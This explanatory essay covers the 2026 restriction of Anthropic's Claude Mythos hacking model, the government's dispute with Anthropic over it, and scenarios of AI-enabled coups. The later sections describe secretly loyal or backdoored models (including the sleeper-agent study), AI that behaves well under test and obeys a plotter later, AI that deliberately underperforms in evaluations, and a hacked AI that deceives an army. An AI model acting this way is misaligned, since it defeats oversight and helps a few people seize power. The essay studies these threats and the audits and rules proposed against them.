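### Whether careful people should stay in the race

Anthropic's defence is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it's better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who don't. Safety-focused developers can study the most capable models, show that safeguards are practical and influence the rules. They can also hold back a dangerous model, as Anthropic did when it restricted access to Claude Mythos in 2026.

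Whether a friendly actor should build first depends on how much safer the careful developer is and how much it speeds up the race. Suppose, to use an invented number, that a careless leader would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A careful developer that enters the race might take the lead, and would then be less likely to cause a disaster. But its entry also makes everyone hurry, which multiplies the risk.

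| Chance that the careful developer leads | Its own chance of disaster | Overall risk if nobody hurries | Increase from hurrying that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 12.5% | 60% |
| 50% | 10% | 15% | 33% |
| 25% | 10% | 17.5% | 14% |
| 50% | 18% | 19% | 5% |

In the last row, even slightly more haste makes the careful developer's entry harmful. The table leaves out the possibility that the developer's entry also makes its rivals safer, which is a large part of Anthropic's case. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic's core business plan is AI that improves itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without such AI. A leader in that position has little time to build defences.

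Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, believes the careful developers are roughly in the position described in the last row. In a speech to the UN Security Council in September 2026, he said the companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. In October, he told their employees to leave in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He wrote that each American company claims that only it would deploy the technology morally, and that the United States must build it before China does. He rejected both claims because he thinks no company and neither country is ready to build such AI safely.

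Bengio also quoted Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic a few weeks earlier. Coxon said the mood there was close to resignation, and that people had accepted that the race was happening and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible. If employees at every company reason this way, the race continues even if most of them would prefer to stop.

Employees who leave lose influence, though. Bengio concedes that employees have far more information and resources than the public. The 2023 revolt also showed that staff who act together can overturn a decision about who runs the company within days, and people who resign one at a time give up that power. Bengio's advice would work best if many people left together, or if they first threatened to leave unless the company met a specific demand, such as creating a safety committee with no ties to management.

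He also offers them somewhere to go. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and the Canadian and German governments have committed more than $200 million to the work. He wrote that LawZero answers to no shareholders and is running its own race to avoid losing control of AI. He says it has a plan to secure billions of dollars more. OpenAI was also a non-profit without shareholders when its founders realized it needed billions and began to argue about who would control it. Public money might let LawZero avoid that argument, unless the governments providing it start their own dispute over control.

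## Claude Mythos and the 2026 dispute over who may use it

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its newest AI model was too good at hacking to release to the public. It still wanted some organisations to use the model, so it had to choose which ones. By July the US government had forced the company to withdraw the model's successor and then allowed it back. According to CNBC's sources, the government had also taken over choosing the users.

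### Anthropic picks the first users

To break into a computer system, an attacker has to find a flaw in its software and work out how to exploit it. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April, that AI could now do both better than all but the most skilled people. Its model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Defenders need much the same skills as attackers, because they have to find a flaw before they can repair it.

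Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, got access along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. The company was then adding about 150 organisations.

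The partners could use Mythos Preview but didn't receive its weights. The model ran on computers belonging to Anthropic or a large cloud company, so Anthropic could end a partner's access at any time. WHO has no such power over the two laboratories that hold smallpox. Being able to end access makes restrictions on an AI model easier to enforce than restrictions on a virus, but it also gives the company power over anyone who comes to depend on the model.

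Anthropic itself chose who got access. Two of the launch partners, Amazon and Google, are also large investors in the company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, was using the model by mid-April. Two days later Axios reported that CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian networks, was not on the list, although a bank already had access. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model, and the administration had spent a year shrinking the agency, so CISA's lack of access may not have been Anthropic's fault.

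### How large the jump was

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to make its model look extraordinary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached different conclusions about the two skills.

Mythos Preview was a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The sceptics who had reported that the two models were equally good were relying on results for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

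The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had also started spending far more on looking, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that several AI scanners had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The start-up AISLE claims that even small models that anyone can download recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a flaw that someone else has found may be much easier than finding it.

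*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports continued progress on short hacking puzzles and a significant improvement on simulated attacks with several stages.

This pattern supports the restriction. Attackers who couldn't get Mythos Preview missed the skill that had improved most, while defenders who were left out could still search for flaws with other models. Those defenders were still worse off, because a model that can exploit a flaw can confirm that it is real, which saves people from checking false alarms.

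### The quarrel over military use

Anthropic was already in court with the US government when it announced Mythos Preview. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that such surveillance violated fundamental rights and that AI wasn't reliable enough for such weapons.

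After months of talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws in March 2026. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts, which disagreed.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
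| What Anthropic challenged | One designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The other designation |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |
| What came next | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported that two weeks later the Washington court refused to do the same.

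In her final decision, quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Lin wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling the company a risk, which made little sense if the Pentagon feared sabotage. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's most powerful model at the time.

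The Washington majority gave more weight to what could go wrong in battle. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide which lawful operations the army carries out. That is a good reason to buy AI from another company, but a much weaker one for stopping contractors from using Claude in non-military work. Lin blocked that restriction.

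Anthropic's refusal was a check on the government, and a similar refusal might one day matter in an AI-enabled coup. But a supplier's refusal only constrains a customer that can't get the technology elsewhere, and the Pentagon was soon looking for other suppliers.

The surviving designation remains in effect. After Lin's ruling, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that Anthropic remained a designated risk for the department and its suppliers (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business, though it still had a record stock-market listing in November. As of 20 November, the Washington court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since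 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### From voluntary review to a compulsory order

Mythos Preview also changed how the White House thought about AI releases. In May it was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models before they went on sale, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them.

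The executive order that followed on 2 June was close to this milder version. According to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), officials would develop secret tests of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA would decide, in consultation with other officials, which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model "may" then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. Because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, a department official would be classifying the products of a company that the department was fighting in court.

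A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a slightly stronger model. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards passed questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards and was available only to invited organisations.

On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version, wherever they were. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone that evening.

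In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details. The company believed that a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, had prompted the directive. It had seen a demonstration, which turned up a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new models from any company.

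Anthropic was defending a product, and outsiders can't check its account. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, also report that officials feared someone could get around the safeguards. But Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* says the concern was that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. If so, a sudden ban on foreign users and the government's silence about its reasons are easier to understand.

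In March, the government punished Anthropic for limiting its models too strictly. It later withdrew two of them because their limits were too weak. These positions can be consistent, since a government may want strict limits for other users and none for its own forces, but in both cases it overruled the company's judgment of what was safe.

The order also affected the government's own defenders. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5, though the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. An American official told The Economist's defence editor that the teams that test the agency's network security had lost Mythos because their permission came through Glasswing.

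Senator Mark Warner had alarmed many people by saying that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The same official said Warner had misunderstood a remark about an authorised test of internal networks.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", but kept the right to change the terms. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, reported that the partners were more than 100 American companies and institutions but could not establish which ones. About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing earlier that month.

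OpenAI announced the same day that its new model, GPT-5.6, would at first go only to partners the government had approved, as the administration had requested. The administration lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and users everywhere regained access the next day.

### Gold Eagle and the unpublished rules

In mid-July the White House set up a clearinghouse with private companies to address software weaknesses. That week CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the most advanced models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* calls the programme Gold Eagle and adds that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak,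 OpenAI's equivalent, now needed government approval.

The White House disputed this. An official told CNBC that it doesn't approve private companies' AI releases, and the White House called participation voluntary.

Both accounts could be accurate. A company may be legally free to ignore the government's view of its partner list, but Anthropic had just lost its two best products for nearly three weeks under an order that arrived without notice. After what happened in June, any developer would think hard before refusing a government request, and OpenAI accepted one without being ordered to.

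The administration finished its framework for testing models in August and discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish it. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

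Some secrecy makes sense, because a company that knew the test questions could train its model to look harmless. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish who decides, on what grounds and how a company can object. In The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said it was disappointing that the White House had blocked the release of a framework that shapes access to the most advanced models. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the framework and argued that final decisions by government agencies are public records.

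Companies that wanted to become trusted partners were no better informed. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes this status as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, because partners can use the best models before the public.

### Who decided in December 2026

On 6 October Anthropic began taking applications again, opening an expanded programme with three levels of access for security teams. It moved the Glasswing members into the same programme. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the newest version, Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. The public can use the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology.

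Anthropic's notice about the October programme does not mention government approval. The company may now choose users freely, or officials may still look at the names in private. Either way, the government can ask to see new models early, and in June it used export controls without needing a new law. So Anthropic runs the selection from day to day, but the government can stop it. Outsiders don't know what happens when the two disagree about a particular user.

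### Company or government

Anthropic knows the most about Mythos because it trained the model, tested it for months and can see how people use it. But it knows less than the NSA about which foreign groups are attacking which networks, and it cannot check partners against classified information. A sensible decision needs both kinds of knowledge, but in June the two sides barely combined them. The government sent a letter without details, so Anthropic had to guess what the problem was.

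People can hold the government to account in ways they can't with a company. Voters can replace it, and a firm it treats unlawfully can sue, as Anthropic did with some success. A hospital that Anthropic turns away has no similar right of appeal. But judges and voters can't do much about a government decision if nobody outside the government knows who made it or what the criteria were.

Anthropic and the government could each play favourites when deciding who may use Mythos. Anthropic gains if its investors and biggest customers get the best tools first, and it could leave out a competitor. The government could reward political supporters, a danger that The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* raised about the June order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the order was a step in the right direction but lacked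 clear criteria for which models it covered.

Government favouritism looks like the more serious danger. A company that Anthropic rejects can try OpenAI, but one that the White House rejects might be shut out of every leading American model. There is some evidence for this concern, since a federal judge found that this administration had punished an AI company for its opinions. But the Washington court saw no retaliation in the designation it reviewed, so the legal question is still open.

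Foreign users have little protection from either. Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries, and British government testers had helped Anthropic check Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The order of 12 June cut them all off. *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* (Paganini, 2026) notes that the order applied to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, America's closest intelligence partners, and that they had no warning. The article's headline repeats the story that the official later corrected. When access returned on 26 June, American organisations got it first.

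This was also bad for security in the narrow sense. Much of the world runs on the same software, so a flaw that a British or Australian team fails to find may also exist in an American power station. Ten days after the order, the five countries' intelligence agencies jointly warned that AI could sharply change the threat from hackers within months. An ally that can lose its best defensive tool on a Friday evening has good reason to build its own or to rely on models that nobody can switch off, and either would increase the number of holders.

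Anthropic has suggested that in the medium term an independent body of companies and public agencies might be the best place for this work. After the June order it also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. That standard is a good one, even though Anthropic called for it after losing under unfair rules. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, likewise saw the episode as a sign that Washington lacked a system for such decisions. Without nationalising any company, Congress could publish criteria for trusted partners and let rejected applicants appeal.

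### How long a restriction lasts

Keeping Mythos from attackers helps only until they can get something as good. Epoch AI estimates that if the leading models had followed the old trend, they would have reached Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws around November 2026, seven months after its launch. The interval for that estimate runs from July 2026 to May 2027.

Most of those models come with safeguards, and their developers can ban a user who misuses them. The restriction loses most of its value once an open-weight model catches up, because people can run a model with published weights on their own computers and remove its safeguards. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the American leaders. The table shows when an open-weight model might match Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws, adding three possible gaps to Epoch AI's estimates.

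| How far open-weight models trail | If Mythos was 3 months ahead of trend | If it was 7 months ahead | If it was 13 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | October 2026 | February 2027 | August 2027 |
| 6 months | January 2027 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| 12 months | July 2027 | November 2027 | May 2028 |

These dates are based on the old rate of progress and would be earlier if progress has accelerated. They also don't cover finding flaws, where AISLE's results suggest that open-weight models were already useful in the spring. If someone stole Mythos's weights, the table would no longer apply.

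A head start of this length is worth having if defenders use it. If they repaired a tenth of the remaining serious flaws each month, an invented rate, they would have fixed 27% of the original total after three months, 52% after seven and 75% after thirteen. The suspension in June lasted 19 days, about 9% of a seven-month head start. Defenders lost less time than that if they could fall back on the earlier Mythos Preview, but the suspension did nothing to slow anyone building a rival model.

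Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that China was more likely to catch up the longer American companies had no system for releasing new models widely, in an interview carried in Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*. The effect may be smaller than she suggests, because a ban on sales does not by itself stop a company from using a model in its own research. But the June order also locked out Anthropic's foreign researchers, which would have slowed its work directly.

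The administration has considered extending its framework to open-weight models, according to The Daily Signal. The extension could delay an American model before its release, when a delay is still useful, but it would not bind Chinese developers, who publish the best open-weight models.

Anthropic has also released several versions of Mythos since April, and attackers don't yet have a substitute for whichever is newest. Restricting any single model therefore delays attackers by only months, but the power to decide who gets the best model lasts as long as the models keep improving.

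## AI-enabled coups, in which the lawful holder is the threat

Restricting Claude Mythos kept it from many hackers and spies, but it did not restrain the leaders of Anthropic or the US government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) concluded in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, that a small group, or even one person, could use much more capable AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. The most likely plotters are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials, all of whom could control the technology lawfully until they misused it.

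### Why coups have needed helpers

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some of them with very few soldiers. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. But a small force wins only if the rest of the army does not intervene. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied Ghana's coups, argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters try to convince everyone that they have already won. Mature democracies rarely have coups, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be too.

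A ruler still needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official carried out the order, but the resignations caused an outcry, and Nixon was out of office within a year.

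AI workers could remove this check. Davidson and colleagues cite a forecast that the largest AI company will have enough chips by 2030 for about 10^23 operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between 1 million (10^23 / 10^17) and 10 billion (10^23 / 10^13) AI workers. Each could work all 8,760 hours in a year, almost five times the hours of an average American worker, so together they could do the work of about 5 million to 50 billion people.

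That range is too wide to indicate much about what the company could achieve. But even the low end is nearly 40 times the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project, and the person in charge wouldn't have to persuade any of those workers.

Replacing soldiers also requires robots. Davidson and colleagues quote a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might eventually cost less than $1, but they say robotics still has to improve a lot. The AI they have in mind would surpass the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, which no model did in April 2025. Mythos has since come close in hacking, but no army has replaced its soldiers with machines.

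### AI that obeys the person at the top

Many researchers worry more about AI seizing power for itself than about people using AI to stage a coup. Solving alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what its developers intend, would remove the first danger but not the second. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025), the forum post that announced the report, points out how similar the two threats are. In both, people build superhuman AI and it takes over. In a coup, it does so for the few people who control it, and well-aligned AI would serve them better than poorly aligned AI.

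The simplest version is AI that openly obeys the head of an institution. Davidson and colleagues don't expect this by default, since people would look closely at any AI entering the army or civil service. But leaders like obedient staff and have the authority to push for them. It is also hard to write down what an AI should do when the law, its orders and ordinary ethics conflict.

One path to a coup could begin with an army buying robots to replace soldiers as tensions with a rival power rise. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody settles which takes priority.

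A few years later, he could plausibly lose an election, call the result fraudulent and order the robots to secure parliament. His AI advisers would supply a legal argument that human officers might have dismissed but the robots would accept.

With enough computing power, a leader's advisers could search for an argument that works on the particular AI controlling the army's robots, even if the argument is bad. They could also give the robots false information, because a robot may have much less information about what is going on than a soldier who reads the news and talks to friends. The army wouldn't need to be fully automated, since a few battalions have often been enough to carry out a coup.

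### Secret loyalties

An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users but works for someone else. It would pursue its real master's interests flexibly, even in situations nobody had foreseen, whereas a backdoor makes a model misbehave when it receives a particular input.

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that hidden behaviour can survive later training, but reacting to a date is much simpler than plotting for years.

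Davidson and colleagues worry most about the leaders of AI companies. In their scenario, a chief executive replaces the company's researchers with AI that openly obeys him, then tells it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. No human is left in the process to notice, and each generation passes the loyalty on to the next. Eventually the army buys drones and command systems that the company's AI helped design. These systems pass the army's tests because they behave well until they receive the order. The chief executive can then take over the capital without holding any military rank.

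In this scenario, the army's tests come too late because the decisive step happened inside a company, perhaps several generations of AI earlier, when the only product was software that wrote other software.

### Exclusive access

A group could also seize power without robots or secret loyalties if nobody else had AI as good as theirs. Davidson and colleagues expect that fewer companies will be able to afford the most advanced models as costs rise. The leading company could also widen its lead quickly once AI does all the research. Davidson gives a 40% chance that the first four months after that point will bring as much progress as three ordinary years. If that happens, a company four months ahead would have a lead like ChatGPT's over GPT-2, a 2019 model that had trouble staying on one subject for a page.

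Access could narrow inside the leading company too. Its researchers need the best models today to build the next ones, but they would lose access if AI replaced them. A chief executive could demand unmonitored use to work faster, and a minister could demand it for national security.

In one of the report's scenarios, an army is still made up of people, but most of them take strategic advice from the same AI. A few officers cleared to use the most advanced hacking tools believe that the civilian government is about to betray the country. They hack the AI and make it tell everyone else that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Then they occupy the main government buildings unopposed. In Singh's account, plotters had to convince people that a coup had succeeded by other means, such as by capturing a radio station and hoping that people believed the broadcast.

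### Keeping out thieves without losing witnesses

The officers in that scenario could act alone because the army had restricted its most dangerous tools to a few trusted people. That is sensible protection against thieves and foreign spies, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice an abuse.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each person with access to a powerful AI has a 5% chance of noticing and reporting a plot by the leadership, and a 0.1% chance per year of leaking or stealing the model.

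| People with access | Chance that someone reports the plot | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |

The table assumes that people decide independently. If the leader picked all 100 for their loyalty, they might be no better than five.

It also assumes that everyone who can see an abuse can steal the model, but an inspector could read records of what the leadership asks the AI to do without being able to copy its weights. Davidson and colleagues recommend security that works even against senior executives, so that the head of a company couldn't get a version without safeguards. They also want companies to share information about what their models can do and how they use their computing power. These measures protect against both thieves and insiders. However, records of these requests would contain secrets, and governments would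 be reluctant to let outsiders read what their generals had asked.

### Rules and audits

Davidson and colleagues want companies and governments to agree on what counts as legitimate use of AI before anyone has the power to abuse it. Under their rules, AI would refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into a model or get around security. Government AI would not serve partisan interests, and no single person could direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Companies would write such rules into their contracts and the documents that describe how their models should behave.

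Independent auditors could check whether a company keeps these rules. Legislatures and courts would have to do most of the checking of the government's own use, and they mostly lack the technical staff for it. A powerful leader could also simply abolish the rules, and Davidson and colleagues admit that this could happen to many of their remedies. They reply that one side can't remove all of them alone. For instance, a president can't easily rewrite limits that a supplier has built into its product, although the Pentagon responded to Anthropic's limits by punishing the company and looking for other suppliers.

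The rules are easier to agree on now, while nobody knows who will be in charge when AI becomes capable enough to enable a coup. A chief executive who wouldn't mind having such power himself still has good reason to keep it from a rival or a hostile president.

Rules don't help if the AI only pretends to follow them, so auditors would also have to look for secret loyalties in the models and in their training data and code. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

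This is encouraging, but a superhuman AI would probably hide an objective better than that model did, and it could deliberately perform badly when its abilities were tested. Auditors would need their own AI to keep up. If the best AI for the job came from the company under audit, it might share the loyalty they were looking for.

Auditors also have to be independent of the person they might expose. On 29 September 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. That is a weak safeguard against a plot by a chief executive. In 2023, when all of OpenAI's staff were human, its board couldn't keep Altman out for even a week after firing him, and a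 chief executive with AI staff might be harder to remove.

### AI that obeys the law

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, suggested two requirements to restrain the leading company. AI companies would have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and they would need internal controls that made it hard for the chief executive, or anyone else, to secretly train a model to do otherwise.

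If this worked, every copy of the model would behave like the officials who refused Nixon's order, and a plotter couldn't get around them by finding a more willing subordinate. Cotra says a third party would have to verify it. That party would need to watch the training itself, because an AI that recognised a test could refuse an illegal order during it and obey the same order later.

The law is often unclear in a constitutional crisis. Two authorities may each claim to be the legal government, and an AI would have to choose between them or do nothing. Plotters can also change the law first. In March 1933, under heavy intimidation, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws on its own. An AI that followed the letter of the law would have obeyed most of what the regime ordered after that.

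Armies may not want machines that can refuse orders. Current military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. The judges in Washington who upheld the Pentagon's action against Anthropic worried about AI shutting down in the middle of an operation. A robot that misread a lawful order could also get people killed.

Limiting the AI to refusal would make mistakes less dangerous. A robot that wrongly refuses to storm a building leaves people to decide what to do next. If the robot arrested the general who gave the order, it would be enforcing its own reading of the constitution, and whoever trained it would have great influence over that reading.

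### Several suppliers for critical systems

Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy critical AI, including military AI, from several independent suppliers. How much this helps depends on what the honest suppliers' machines do during a coup.

Suppose the army splits its robots equally among three suppliers, and each supplier's systems have a 10% chance (another invented number) of being secretly loyal to a plotter.

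| What the plotter needs | One supplier | Three independent suppliers | Three suppliers whose systems come from the same AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots from any one supplier | 10% | 27% | 10% |
| Robots from at least two of the three | 10% | 3% | 10% |

Buying robots from three suppliers makes a coup more likely if a third of the robots can win while the others stand by, because the plotter then has three chances to succeed. This risk seems worth taking seriously, since 60 soldiers were once enough for a coup. Using several suppliers works only if the remaining robots have orders to resist, and those orders need careful limits.

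The situation in the last column is also realistic. Defence contractors might all design their products with the leading company's AI because they couldn't compete otherwise. A purchasing department that only counted its suppliers would miss this shared dependence, so somebody would have to trace where each system came from, including the AI that designed it.

### Selling or sharing the best models

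Cotra also proposes making AI companies sell any model they use internally. She fears that a company could otherwise get so far ahead that nobody else's AI could defend against it, and people might "rely entirely on Claude" to protect them from Claude. Keeping several companies at a similar level would also prevent this, but she thinks it would be hard to arrange and that a closer race would leave less time for safety work.

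The third party checking compliance with this rule would need to know about every model running inside the company. It could compare the company's computing power with its reported activities, although the company might hide a secret model among thousands of legitimate experiments. The company could also comply on paper by charging a price almost nobody could pay, or by selling a version with strict safeguards while keeping one without them.

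Customers would probably also have much less computing power than the company. If the company ran ten million copies of a model and a government agency could afford ten thousand, the company would be stronger even though both had the same technology. Under the rule, outsiders would still know how capable the best AI was, which Davidson and colleagues worry a small group could otherwise keep secret.

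Wider access increases the risk of misuse, which is why Anthropic restricted Mythos. The think tank CFG similarly argues that open-weight models prevent power from becoming concentrated but require strong defences against misuse.

Davidson and colleagues propose sharing the most powerful capabilities with several independent institutions, which is much narrower than selling them to everyone. Suppose each user has a one in ten million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Under Sotos's formula, the risk is about 0.2% a year with 20 institutions of 1,000 users each, and almost 10% with a million customers. Safeguards on the public version would reduce the risk from those customers, but would also make that version less useful for defending against the company.

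Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that she was excited about making sure several branches of government have access to the best AI. A court or parliament with such a system could check a president's claims without relying on the president's experts. But somebody has to choose which institutions get access, and in 2026 the White House had a large say in who could use the best models. A president who wanted to escape supervision would have a reason to deny access to the opposition in Congress.

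### The 23% estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved. If there is a 40% chance that both assumptions hold, the chance that they hold and this outcome follows is about 9%.

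The 9% figure is mostly a matter of judgement. It combines one author's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The model can make the author's beliefs consistent with each other, but it can't supply new evidence. The author gives wide ranges around the total. By multiplying guesses together, 80,000 Hours estimated about a 0.3% chance of stable totalitarianism over the next century, roughly a thirtieth of the 9%. A few people could control the future without running a totalitarian state, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

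The breakdown by route is more useful than the total because readers can check the argument behind it. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, because such a leader has to get past a government that can see the company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. Heads of government play a part in most of the 23%. In the likeliest routes, an autocratic country pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, or the leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company.

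If this is right, Cotra's proposals address the smaller part of the problem. Law-following AI would also hinder a president who teamed up with a company, but that president might be in charge of enforcing the rule. A reader named Linch told Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that the executive branch might then control the details of what AI is trained to value. The autocratic route is harder still to address, since an autocrat is unlikely to welcome auditors from abroad.

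### Whether other institutions would react in time

Sceptics can point out that governments have been quick to act against AI companies. In June 2026, Anthropic's two best models went offline the same evening after a single letter from Washington. The company had no armed force and didn't try to resist.

Davidson and colleagues expect a more careful company to be harder to stop. Large antitrust cases often take years, a monopoly is legal in the United States if it hasn't behaved anti-competitively, and delaying a political decision is usually easier than getting one made. A company might even dominate a country without breaking any law, by growing faster than everyone else until it owned most of the economy.

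No company today earns as much as 1% of the world's output, according to 80,000 Hours. If one reached 1% and then doubled its output every year while the rest of the economy grew by 3%, it would produce half of the world's output in about seven years, and any competent government would notice that. If its output grew tenfold each year, it would get there in about two years, which is less time than many antitrust cases take. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how fast robots and factories can multiply, which nobody knows yet.

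Stopping a head of government is a different problem because the police and the army work for that person. In March 2026, an American judge took only weeks to suspend most of the measures against Anthropic. But court orders depend on officials to carry them out. If AI that obeyed the president had replaced those officials, an equally quick order could have had no effect.

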